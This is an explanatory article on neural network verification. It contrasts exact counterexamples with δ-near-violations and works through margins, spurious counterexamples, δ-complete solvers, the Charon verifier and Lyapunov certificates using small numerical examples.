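# Near-violations and exact counterexamples in neural network verification

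## What are an exact counterexample and a near-violation?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set, or to show that it does not. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a fault between the tested points, because a network's inputs vary continuously. A program that does this kind of proof, called a verifier, handles the whole set at once.

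When a network fails a requirement, a verifier should produce an input that demonstrates the failure. An exact counterexample is an allowed input on which the network breaks the requirement. A near-violation is an allowed input on which the network meets the requirement, but by no more than a small threshold the user chose beforehand. Some tools report either one under the same heading, although only an exact counterexample disproves the claim that the network meets the requirement.

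### Classifiers and properties

Most of the work concerns classifiers. A classifier with n inputs and m classes is a function N that takes n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns m scores, one per class. The predicted class is normally the one with the highest score. The network alternates between linear steps, which multiply numbers by weights and add constants, and a nonlinear activation function. The usual activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

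A property pairs an input region with a required kind of output, and it holds when every input in the region produces that kind of output. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier Charon, writes a property as a pair (I, K), where I is the region and K is the class that the network must assign to every point in I. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair of logical conditions, one on the input and one on the output, which also covers requirements that don't name a single class.

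The commonest property is local robustness. Take a reference input x₀, let each of its coordinates move by at most ε (the perturbation radius), and require the predicted class to stay the same throughout the resulting box. Katz and colleagues tried five arbitrary points on one collision-avoidance network, each at five radii. Around one point their verifier, Reluplex, found a class-changing input at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at radius 0.025. Around another it proved robustness at radius 0.1, after 14,560 seconds of computing. (They write δ for the radius. Anderson and colleagues use the same letter for a gap between scores, which is a different quantity altogether.)

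That network belongs to the other standard example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The *lowest* score marks the best action, so the sign of a difference between scores is easy to misread.

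Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and property 2 has become a popular test case. It covers situations in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these situations, clear of conflict must not get the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five actions. Reluplex found a counterexample on 35 of the 36 networks to which the property applies and proved the property on the remaining one. Katz and colleagues report that the failures later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may recommend more turning even when the intruder is far away. An exact counterexample therefore proves that the network violates the property, but not that the network is at fault.

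### The margin

Anderson and colleagues give a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and two classes, 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)  and  h₂ = max(0, 2x + 1)

score of class 0 = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1

score of class 1 = −h₁ + h₂ + 2

At x = 0, the hidden units are 0 and 1, the scores are 2 and 3, and the network outputs class 1. (The paper mistakenly gives the scores as 1 and 3, which lead to the same class.) At x = 2, the scores are 8 and 6, and the network outputs class 0.

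Suppose the property requires class 1. Neither score matters by itself, only the gap between them, and that gap is the margin:

F(x) = score of the required class − highest other score

For this network, h₂ cancels in the subtraction, which leaves F(x) = 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1). The margin is 1 until x reaches 1, then drops by 3 for each unit that x increases.

| x | Score of class 0 | Score of class 1 | Margin F(x) |
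|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 5.333 | 5.333 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The minimum margin, m*, is the smallest value that F takes in the input region. If m* is above zero, the network chooses the required class for every input in the region, so checking this one number replaces checking infinitely many inputs. Li, Song and Li (2026) state the verification problem in this form in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

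The row for x = 4/3 shows why the definition of a counterexample has to cover ties. On the region [−1, 4/3], the margin is positive everywhere except at the right-hand end, where it is exactly zero. Anderson and colleagues assign an input to a class only if that class scores strictly higher than every other, so a tie is a failure. Li and colleagues likewise count F(x) = 0 as a counterexample. So does a sample query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the common language for writing such properties, because it defines a counterexample with "less than or equal". But *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) accepts ties. Two correct tools could therefore return opposite answers on this region.

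If ties count as failures, an exact counterexample is an allowed input with F(x) ≤ 0. Anderson and colleagues also define a looser notion, the δ-counterexample. For a chosen δ > 0, this is an allowed input at which the required class leads some other class by δ or less, or equivalently, F(x) ≤ δ. Every exact counterexample is therefore also a δ-counterexample for any δ. Near-violations are the δ-counterexamples with 0 < F(x) ≤ δ.

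On the region [−1, 1.3] with δ = 0.2, the minimum margin is 0.1, at x = 1.3, so the property holds and no exact counterexample exists. But F(x) ≤ 0.2 when 3(x − 1) ≥ 0.8, so every x from about 1.267 to 1.3 is a δ-counterexample, and all of these are near-violations. If the region is extended to [−1, 1.4], the inputs from about 1.333 up are exact counterexamples, and those from about 1.267 to just below 1.333 are still near-violations. A tool that guarantees only a δ-counterexample may return a point from either range.

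Suppose a tool reports every input whose margin is at or below a threshold t. With t = 0 it reports only exact counterexamples, with a positive t it also reports near-violations, and with a negative t it reports only failures at least as large as the threshold requires. A positive t can produce a false alarm, where the tool reports a failure although the property holds, as with t = 0.2 on [−1, 1.3]. A negative t can produce a missed failure. For example, with t = −0.3 a tool would report nothing on [−1, 1.4], where the lowest margin is −0.2. Users can also set thresholds on the network's confidence in its prediction, or on the share of inputs in the region that fail.

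### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that it found a proof covering the whole region, "violated" means that it found an input that breaks the property, and "unknown" means that it found neither, because time ran out or its method was too coarse. The annual competition for these tools uses the same three verdicts. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the file given to a tool describes the counterexamples rather than the desired behaviour, which confuses newcomers. "Unsatisfiable" is therefore the good result, because it means that no input fits the description of a failure. Katz and colleagues report their results the same way, with UNSAT where a property holds and SAT where it fails.

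A sound verifier returns "verified" only when the property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, always reaches either a proof or an exact counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool PyRAT in both terms. PyRAT is sound because its computed output bounds always enclose the network's true outputs. It is complete on ReLU networks because, given enough time, it always determines whether the property is true or false.

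Papers define "sound" differently, which matters for near-violations. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call an algorithm sound only if both its proofs are valid and its counterexamples are genuine. Anderson and colleagues require only valid proofs. A tool that returns x = 1.3 as a failure on [−1, 1.3] can therefore be sound by Anderson and colleagues' definition but not by Boetius and colleagues'. Describing a tool as "sound" may not mean that its counterexamples are genuine.

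A complete verifier with a time limit can still return "unknown", because completeness does not guarantee a fast answer. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier, Reluplex, ran out of time on at least one network for two of the ten ACAS Xu properties they tested.

The small network shows how a coarse method can fail to decide a property. Interval arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues use as their example of an incomplete method, takes a range of inputs and computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. For inputs in [−1, 1.3], it bounds h₁ between 0 and 0.3 and h₂ between 0 and 3.6. The score of class 0 then lies between 1 and 5.2, and that of class 1 between 1.7 and 5.6. Subtracting the class 0 range from the class 1 range puts the margin between −3.5 and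 4.6. That range includes zero, so the method can neither prove nor refute the property, although the true minimum margin is 0.1.

The method bounds the two scores separately, so it does not account for both containing the same h₂. If the verifier subtracts the two score formulas first, h₂ cancels, and the same arithmetic places 1 − 3h₁ between 0.1 and 1, which proves the property. The network is the same in both calculations, so the earlier "unknown" result came from how the bounds were computed. Li and colleagues build the margin into the problem this way, by multiplying the network's output by a matrix that takes the differences.

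### Spurious counterexamples

That failed attempt also contains an output that the real network cannot produce, which people easily confuse with a near-violation. Such outputs appear because most verifiers reason about a simplified model that allows every output of the real network and some others. Interval arithmetic gives a crude model of this kind, while more refined tools replace each ReLU with straight-line bounds. In an example from Li and colleagues, a ReLU's input ranges from −4 to 4, and the upper bound is the line from (−4, 0) to (4, 4). At input 0 the true output is 0, but the model allows anything up to 2.

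A property proved for such a simplified model also holds for the network, because the model includes all of the network's behaviour. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a failure in the model may not occur in the network, because it may come from behaviour that the simplification added. Li and colleagues define a spurious counterexample as an input that violates the property in the simplified model but satisfies it in the real network.

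In the interval model of the small network, the box of possible outputs includes scores of 5.2 for class 0 and 1.7 for class 1, which would be a severe violation, but no input produces that pair. The model doesn't record which input goes with which output, so it allows x = −1 as a counterexample. In the real network, x = −1 gives scores of 1 and 2, and this margin of 1 is the largest the network reaches. So x = −1 is a spurious counterexample and, with δ = 0.2, is far from being a near-violation.

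An input can be both a spurious counterexample and a near-violation. If the verifier's model had produced x = 1.3 as a counterexample, it would also have been spurious, since its true margin is 0.1, and that small margin makes it a near-violation. "Spurious" describes an error in the verifier's model, whereas "near-violation" describes the scores the network computes. Refining the model removes spurious counterexamples but doesn't change the network's margin at x = 1.3.

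For the same reason, a verifier's internal numbers are a poor guide to how close a network is to failing. Fukuda and colleagues give an example of a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output plus 2.5 must stay positive. Their simplified model first returns −2.7 for the whole problem, with a spurious counterexample. The verifier then splits the problem in two by fixing one ReLU as on or off, a strategy called branch and bound. The two parts return −2.52 and −2.65, both with spurious counterexamples. Another round of splitting gives four parts. Two return positive values (0.23 and 0.24), which proves the property for those parts. Another returns −0.75 and needs more splitting, and the last returns −2 with a real counterexample.

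The figure of −2.7 is a pessimistic estimate for a region, not the margin of a particular input. The property does fail in this example, although the individual early candidates are false alarms, as Fukuda and colleagues call them. A verifier that stopped at the first step and reported a violation would have reached the right conclusion from the wrong evidence.

### Properties built from "and" and "or"

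The margin defined so far suits the requirement that one class must win, but Property 2 has a different form, and many safety requirements combine several conditions. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give a general recipe, called the satisfaction function. They write each basic condition as "some quantity is at least zero". For conditions joined by "and", they take the minimum of the quantities, because every condition must hold. For conditions joined by "or", they take the maximum, because one is enough. The result is a single number for each input, which is negative exactly when the property fails for that input.

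The ordinary margin, F(x), is the simplest case of "and". Class K must beat class 1, class 2 and every other rival, so F(x) is the minimum of class K's leads over them, which is the lead over the strongest rival.

Property 2 is a case of "or". Clear of conflict, with score y₁, escapes being the worst advisory if y₂ is at least as high, or y₃, or y₄, or y₅. The maximum of the four differences gives

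f(x) = −y₁ + max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

As an invented example, suppose clear of conflict scores 5 and the other advisories score 3, 4, 2 and 1. Then f = −5 + 4 = −1 and the property fails. The maximum must include only the other four advisories. If it also includes y₁, the same scores give −5 + 5 = 0, and no scores can make the result negative. A verifier that counts a tie as a pass would then prove property 2 on all 36 networks, including the 35 on which Reluplex found counterexamples.

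Property 8 needs both operations. After a "weak left" advisory, and with plenty of vertical separation, the network must choose either clear of conflict (y₁) or weak left (y₂). This means that for each of the other three advisories, at least one of y₁ and y₂ must be lower than that advisory's score. The satisfaction function takes the larger of yⱼ − y₁ and yⱼ − y₂ for each remaining advisory j, and then takes the smallest result. With invented scores of 4, 2, 3, 5 and 6, the three results are 1, 3 and 4, so the property holds by a margin of 1. On the real network, Reluplex found an input that violates the property, which confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had already seen in simulation.

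Competition files describe counterexamples to a property, so an "and" in the property becomes an "or" in the file, and vice versa. Robustness means that the required class scores higher than every other class, so a counterexample needs only one other class to score at least as high. Ladner and colleagues note that the robustness condition is therefore written in the file as an "or". For property 2, the file uses an "and" because a counterexample requires clear of conflict to score higher than all four of the others.

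A satisfaction function gives one number per input, but what that number measures depends on the property. Property 1 of ACAS Xu requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500, so its satisfaction function is 1500 − y₁, the distance to a fixed limit. For property 2, the function is a difference between two scores. SpecRepair's full formula takes the minimum across all the properties in a specification, which is harmless as long as only the sign matters. But a threshold of 0.2 applied to that minimum would mean one thing when property 1 supplies the lowest value and another when property 2 does. Even for a single property, the number depends on how the requirement is written. Rewriting "y₁ is at most 1500" as "2y₁ is at most 3000" doubles the margin without changing the requirement.

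### What the size of a margin means

The same freedom exists inside the network. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 10 makes every score ten times as large. The same class still wins at each x, so the exact counterexamples don't change, but the margin becomes 10 − 30·max(0, x − 1). On [−1, 1.3] its minimum rises from 0.1 to 1, so with δ still at 0.2 there are no near-violations. On [−1, 1.4] the only ones left lie between about 1.327 and 1.333. Restoring the original set requires raising δ to 2.

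Knowing that a network has no near-violations at δ = 0.2 is of little use without knowing how large its scores usually are, and comparing two networks at the same δ can be badly misleading. Exact counterexamples do not have this problem because their threshold is zero, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by ten.

A margin measures a difference in scores, so an input with margin 0.1 need not have a real failure close by. Anderson and colleagues describe a returned input as "within δ of being a true counterexample", which could suggest a distance between inputs, but their formal definition measures δ in scores and does not include how far the input would have to move.

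What does connect scores to distances is a bound on slope. The networks that Anderson and colleagues consider are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that there is a constant M such that the output never changes by more than M times the change in the input. Apply this to the margin. If F(x) is positive and F(x′) is zero or negative, the margin has dropped by at least F(x) on the way from x to x′, so

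distance from x to x′ ≥ F(x) / M

For the small network, M = 3. At x = 1.3 the bound is 0.1/3, or about 0.033, which is exactly the distance to the nearest exact counterexample, at 4/3. At x = −1 the margin is 1 and the bound is 1/3, but the true distance to 4/3 is 7/3, seven times as much. The bound equals the true distance only when the margin falls at the steepest possible rate from the start, and from x = −1 it stays flat for two units first. Multiplying the scores by 10 doesn't change the bound, because F and M both grow tenfold and 10/30 is still 1/3. Overestimating M makes the bound weaker but still true.

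There is no corresponding bound on how far a near-violation can be from an exact counterexample. A slope limit caps how fast the margin can fall but does not guarantee that it falls. If class 0 in the small network instead scores h₂ + 1 and class 1 scores h₂ + 1.1, the margin is 0.1 at every x. With δ = 0.2, every input is then a near-violation, and no exact counterexample exists.

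## Why would a verifier settle for a near-violation?

A tool that reports x = 1.3 as a failure on [−1, 1.3] raises a false alarm. Researchers build tools that can do this because, for many networks, no known method always finishes with the exact answer, but methods that tolerate a small error always finish. The error also affects only reports of failure, so a "verified" verdict from such a tool is still a proof.

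### The δ-weakening of a formula

The idea of accepting a near-violation comes from general-purpose solvers, which take a formula about real numbers and look for values that make it true. A verification problem can be posed this way by writing a formula that describes a counterexample. Practical solvers compute with rounded numbers, so a small numerical error could turn a "no" into a "yes". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, changed the question slightly and worked out what such a solver can still guarantee.

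Their recipe first turns every condition in the formula into an equation. A condition g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that can take any value from zero up to a bound larger than g ever reaches. The δ-weakening of the formula then replaces each equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ, for a positive δ that the user chooses. A δ-complete decision procedure must return one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that no values make the original formula true
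- "δ-satisfiable", which means that some values make the δ-weakening true

Applied to the margin, the weakening is true exactly when some allowed input x has F(x) ≤ δ, which makes x a δ-counterexample as defined earlier. An exact counterexample is an allowed x with F(x) ≤ 0, or equivalently, F(x) + v = 0 for some v ≥ 0. The weakening requires only |F(x) + v| ≤ δ. If F(x) is above δ, no v works, because adding v cannot reduce the sum. If F(x) is between 0 and δ, v = 0 works, and if F(x) is negative, v = −F(x) works.

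"Unsatisfiable" and "δ-satisfiable" can both be correct for the same problem. Take δ = 0.2 and the small network from the previous section. On [−1, 1.2] the minimum margin is 0.4, so only "unsatisfiable" is correct. On [−1, 1.4] an exact counterexample exists, so only "δ-satisfiable" is correct. On [−1, 1.3] the minimum margin is 0.1, so both answers are correct, and Gao and colleagues let the solver return either.

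This freedom makes the problem solvable. A program can compute F(x) to any number of digits, but if the digits so far are all zero, it can't determine whether a later one will differ. With the overlap, it never has to. In their proof, Gao and colleagues use a grid over the region, fine enough that the function f in an equation f = 0 changes by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point. The procedure computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If the result is below δ/2 in size at some grid point, the true value there is below 5δ/8 in size, so the weakening holds. If the result is δ/2 or more in size at every grid point, the true value is at least 3δ/8 in size at those points and at least δ/8 everywhere else, so f is never zero. The procedure always stops because the grid is finite, but the grid becomes infinitely fine as δ approaches zero.

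How far the true margin can be from zero depends on which equations the solver weakens. The calculation above treats F as one function. If the formula gives h₁ its own variable, with the equation h₁ = max(0, x − 1), the solver weakens that equation too. With δ = 0.2, the solver may take h₁ to be 0.2 higher than the network would compute, which lowers the margin by 0.6, and it then accepts any result up to 0.2. It could return x ≈ 1.07, where the true margin is 0.8. So "δ-satisfiable" doesn't always mean that the network's margin is within δ of zero. Running the network on the returned input gives the true margin.

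### Where exact answers are out of reach

Algorithms can decide any formula built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly. Gao and colleagues show that the δ-version, which allows a tolerance of δ, is decidable for sine, exponentials and many other functions when the variables have bounded ranges. With some technical limits on the formulas, the δ-version is NP-complete for sine and exponentials, the same complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks.

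Sigmoid and tanh, two common smooth activation functions, are built from the exponential function, and exact verification of networks that use them is an open problem. Logicians have tried since the 1950s to settle whether formulas with addition, multiplication and the exponential are decidable, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that this problem is equivalent to whether exact verification is decidable for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations.

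*Verisig* (2018) shows that exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. It also proves decidability without assuming the conjecture for networks with a single hidden layer, under mild conditions. But *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) still described decidability for smooth activations as resting on contested hypotheses.

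Bournez and colleagues also use a tolerance, but they place the gap differently. Their verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between those distances, either answer is allowed. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activations, even for networks at most six neurons wide. Their verifier must report a network whose outputs come within δ of the forbidden region without entering it. Gao and colleagues' rule would let that network pass.

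### How Charon works

Charon, the verifier by Anderson and colleagues, uses a δ for the more practical reason that its search can miss counterexamples. Its test networks all use ReLU, so undecidability is not the obstacle. Given an input region and a required class K, the basic algorithm works as follows.

1. Search for the input with the lowest margin, using projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves a point in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. Call the result x*.
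2. If F(x*) ≤ 0, return x* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, attempt a proof by abstract interpretation. This pushes the whole region through the network as a simple shape that encloses every output the region can produce. If class K has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, return "verified".
4. If the proof fails, cut the region in two and run the algorithm on each piece. The property holds if both pieces come back "verified".

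The shapes in step 3 are boxes, zonotopes (symmetric polytopes that capture some relations between values), or several of these at once. Zonotopes give tighter enclosures than boxes but require more computation. A learned policy chooses the shape and the position of the cut, based partly on the margin at x* and the location of x*, so even a failed search provides useful information. Anderson and colleagues trained this policy on 12 ACAS Xu properties.

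The Charon paper illustrates the algorithm on a small network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. The property requires class 1 for every point in the square where both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The search finds no counterexample, because the property holds, but an attempt to prove it for the whole square with a zonotope fails. Charon then cuts the square at x₁ = 0.5 and proves the property for the left half. The attempt on the right half fails, so Charon cuts that half at x₂ = 0.42 and proves the lower piece with a box and the upper piece with a zonotope. The three proved pieces cover the square, which completes the proof.

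### Why the exact test may never stop

In the region [−1, 4/3], the small network's only exact counterexample is the right-hand end, where the scores tie. If the search always stops slightly short of that end, say at x = 1.3333, where the margin is 0.0001, Step 2 finds no counterexample. Step 3 cannot succeed either, because any correct enclosure must contain the tie. Charon then cuts the region and proves the left piece, but the same problem recurs on the right piece, so the cutting never ends.

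A search that always found the true minimum would prevent this. But such a search would itself be a complete verifier, and gradient methods don't guarantee finding the minimum, as Anderson and colleagues observe. They instead change one condition in step 2, from F(x*) ≤ 0 to F(x*) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.2, the search on [−1, 4/3] only has to reach x ≈ 1.267.

Their Theorem 5.2 states that the modified algorithm always stops if the region has finite diameter (the largest distance between two of its points) and two assumptions hold. The first is that each cut multiplies the diameter by at most a fixed factor λ < 1. The second is that the diameter of the output enclosure is at most a constant C times the diameter of the input region. After k cuts, each piece of a region of diameter D has diameter at most λᵏD, so its enclosure has diameter at most CλᵏD, which is less than δ/2 for large enough k.

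Suppose the search on such a piece returns a point with F(x*) > δ. The outputs at x* lie inside the enclosure, and moving from them to any other point of the enclosure lowers class K's score by less than δ/2 and raises a rival's by less than δ/2. The lead therefore shrinks by less than δ. Since it was more than δ at x*, it stays positive throughout the enclosure, and the proof in step 3 succeeds. On a small enough piece, the algorithm therefore always finds either a δ-counterexample or a proof.

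For the small network with box enclosures, C is 5, because an input interval of width w gives score ranges at most 4w and 3w wide, and the diagonal of that box is 5w. On [−1, 1.3] with δ = 0.2, the enclosure's diameter must fall below 0.1, so the pieces must be narrower than 0.02, and seven rounds of halving are enough. With δ = 0.002, 14 rounds are enough. Each round can double the number of pieces, so the worst case grows from 128 pieces to 16,384.

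Far more pieces may be needed in many dimensions. If 100 pixels can each vary by the same amount, halving the region's diameter requires cuts in all 100 directions, which could produce 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. Theorem 5.2 guarantees that the verifier eventually stops but gives no useful bound on how long that takes. Keeping cuts away from the region's boundary is also not quite enough to satisfy the first assumption, although Anderson and colleagues say it is. A verifier that keeps cutting a square in the same direction produces ever thinner strips whose length never shrinks. Cutting the longest side near its middle avoids this.

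By the same argument, Charon's exact test can run forever only if some allowed input has a margin of exactly zero, so δ is needed to guarantee termination only in that case. If every margin in the region is positive, the enclosures eventually become small enough for a proof, even with the exact test. If a piece shrinks towards an input with a negative margin, the whole piece eventually consists of counterexamples, so the search will find one. But there is no way to know in advance whether an input with zero margin exists, and even a positive margin can be so small that the proof takes far too long.

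### Which verdict a property gets

Theorem 5.4 also shows that whenever the modified algorithm does not return "verified", it returns a δ-counterexample. This follows almost directly from the procedure, since only step 2 can report a failure. Step 3 still compares the scores with no tolerance, so "verified" still means that every input in the region gets class K.

| Minimum margin m* | Does the property hold? | Verdict of the modified algorithm |
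|---|---|---|
| m* ≤ 0 | No | always a δ-counterexample |
| 0 < m* ≤ δ | Yes | either one |
| m* > δ | Yes | always "verified" |

In the middle row, the verdict can depend on where the search starts, even when the network, the property and δ stay the same. In the earlier example of [−1, 1.3] with δ = 0.2, a search that starts at x = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero, and it returns a margin of 1. A proof method that cancels h₂ then succeeds immediately, and the verdict is "verified". If the search starts at x = 1.2, it follows the gradient down to x = 1.3, finds a margin of 0.1 and reports a failure.

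In the top row, the property fails, but the returned input may be only a near-violation, such as x = 1.3 on [−1, 1.4].

Anderson and colleagues describe these false alarms as occurring "under certain pathological conditions" and point out that users can set δ as close to zero as they like. Their description is fair when δ is tiny compared with the network's usual scores, but when δ is large, margins between 0 and δ are not unusual.

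### What Charon achieved

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 robustness problems for seven image classifiers, six fully connected and one convolutional. Each problem allowed every pixel above a certain brightness to become brighter, up to the maximum, and each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. Charon solved 59.7% more problems than the strongest version of AI², an earlier abstract-interpretation tool that they reimplemented. On the 585 problems for fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

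The difference was greatest for counterexamples. Charon reported failures on 123 of the 585 problems, compared with one for Reluplex and none for ReluVal. Charon's gradient search probably explains much of this difference, because the other two tools did not have one.

The paper never states which δ these experiments used. This doesn't affect the "verified" results, which are exact for any δ. But the 123 failures could include near-violations, and the published figures don't show whether they do. Running the network once on each returned input would have shown which failures were real violations.

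These results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a δ-complete verifier could perform well on the networks of 2019, but Anderson and colleagues did not measure how much δ contributed to that performance.

### ReLU networks don't need a tolerance

An activation pattern records which of a network's ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero). *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that fixing the pattern reduces the whole network to a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Standard solvers can minimize such a function exactly under linear constraints. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so a verifier that goes through them will eventually finish.

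In the small network, h₂ switches on at x = −0.5 and h₁ at x = 1, so the region [−1, 4/3] contains three patterns. The margin is 1 in the first two and 4 − 3x in the third, where it reaches its minimum of exactly 0 at x = 4/3. A verifier that works pattern by pattern can therefore find the exact counterexample by checking three cases, while Charon's exact test could run forever on the same region.

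Verifiers differ in what they split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes input splits, which divide the input region, from neuron splits, which fix one ReLU as on or off. Charon uses input splits, which can continue indefinitely, whereas neuron splits run out once every ReLU is fixed. But neuron splits help only if the verifier uses each choice when it computes bounds, and the simplest methods can't because they bound every neuron independently.

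The number of patterns is still enormous and can reach about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, so practical tools try to settle whole groups of patterns at once and choose their splits carefully. Li and colleagues, for example, use spurious counterexamples to choose which neuron to split next. In their illustration, one neuron's input spans a range of 20 and another's a range of 8. They split the second because, at the spurious counterexample, the simplified model overestimates its output by 2 and the first neuron's by only 1. A rule based on the width of the input range would split the first.

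All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding errors can make a complete verifier's results imprecise too, but that is a separate problem from the one δ is used to solve here.

### What current verifiers do with smooth activations

A sigmoid has no on and off states, and every piece of its curve is still curved however finely a verifier divides it, so splitting never turns the network into an affine function. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes case splitting as most typical for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, but tools have also used it successfully on others.

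*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, GenBaB. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2023 and 2024 verification competitions. GenBaB splits the range of a neuron's possible inputs at a chosen point and encloses the activation function on each side between two straight lines. For a ReLU the only sensible split is at zero, but for a sine or a sigmoid the best point depends on the range. GenBaB computes good points in advance, by minimising the area between the upper and lower lines, and stores them in a table. During verification it discards each subproblem whose margin has a lower bound above zero, and it stops when no subproblems are left or time runs out.

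This let Shi and colleagues verify 60% of the properties on one network with sine activations, up from 4%. Sine makes the general exact problem undecidable, but many individual cases can still be proved.

GenBaB has no δ, so it keeps splitting where Charon would return a near-violation, and it may run out of time. Neither a near-violation nor a timeout settles whether the property holds, but a near-violation at least gives the user a particular input to examine. The user could mistake that input for a counterexample, which is not a risk with a timeout.

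### Choosing δ in dReal

The δ of Gao and colleagues is still in everyday use in dReal, a solver that divides the input region into ever smaller boxes until it reaches the chosen precision. dReal accepts all the usual components of a network, including sigmoid, tanh and softmax. *Generate and Verify* (2020) used it to check image-processing networks, and notes that after an inconclusive result a user can run dReal again with a smaller δ, but may never get a definite answer.

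Rerunning the solver with smaller and smaller δ eventually yields a proof if the minimum margin is positive, because every δ below that margin forces the answer "unsatisfiable". On [−1, 1.3], any δ below 0.1 is enough. If the property fails, every run returns "δ-satisfiable", and the user cannot tell from that answer alone whether a smaller δ would give a proof. Evaluating the network at the inputs the solver returns can resolve this, because one of them may be an exact counterexample.

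A smaller δ also increases running time. *LinSyn* (2022), which uses dReal to check straight-line bounds on activation functions, uses δ = 10⁻⁷ because it gave tight bounds at an acceptable running time. LinSyn has to shift each bound by an extra δ before dReal can verify it, which makes every bound slightly looser.

### Lyapunov certificates

In some problems a positive δ always causes false alarms, because the condition holds with no margin at one known point. The standard example comes from control theory, where a controller should bring a system, such as a pendulum, to rest at an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of the system, as energy does. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system settles at the equilibrium. Engineers can train a neural network to serve as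 V and use a verifier to check both conditions throughout a region.

At the equilibrium, V and its rate of change are zero, so both conditions have zero margin there and very small margins nearby. A verifier may therefore treat points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as potential counterexamples, as *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes.

If a system's state x changes at the rate −x, it decays towards 0, and V(x) = x² is a valid Lyapunov function. V changes at the rate −2x², so the condition that V decreases holds with a margin of 2x². With δ = 0.0002, every state with |x| ≤ 0.01 still counts as a near-violation. LinSyn's δ of 10⁻⁷ shrinks this interval to |x| ≤ 0.00022. Because the margin grows with the square of the distance from 0, making the interval ten times smaller requires a δ a hundred times smaller, and no positive δ removes the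 interval entirely.

Even without a δ, a solver that works with intervals has the same difficulty that Charon's exact test has at x = 4/3. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that dReal's enclosures of the two conditions contain zero near the equilibrium, so dReal cannot certify the conditions there.

The usual remedy is to leave out a small ball around the equilibrium and verify the rest. That paper does so, and so does *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026), to keep numbers from becoming too small for the computer to represent. In the example, excluding |x| < 0.01 leaves a minimum margin of 0.0002, so the verifier must produce a proof for any δ smaller than that. The radius and δ have to be chosen together, because a user who excludes a ball ten times smaller but keeps the same δ may get the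 false alarms back.

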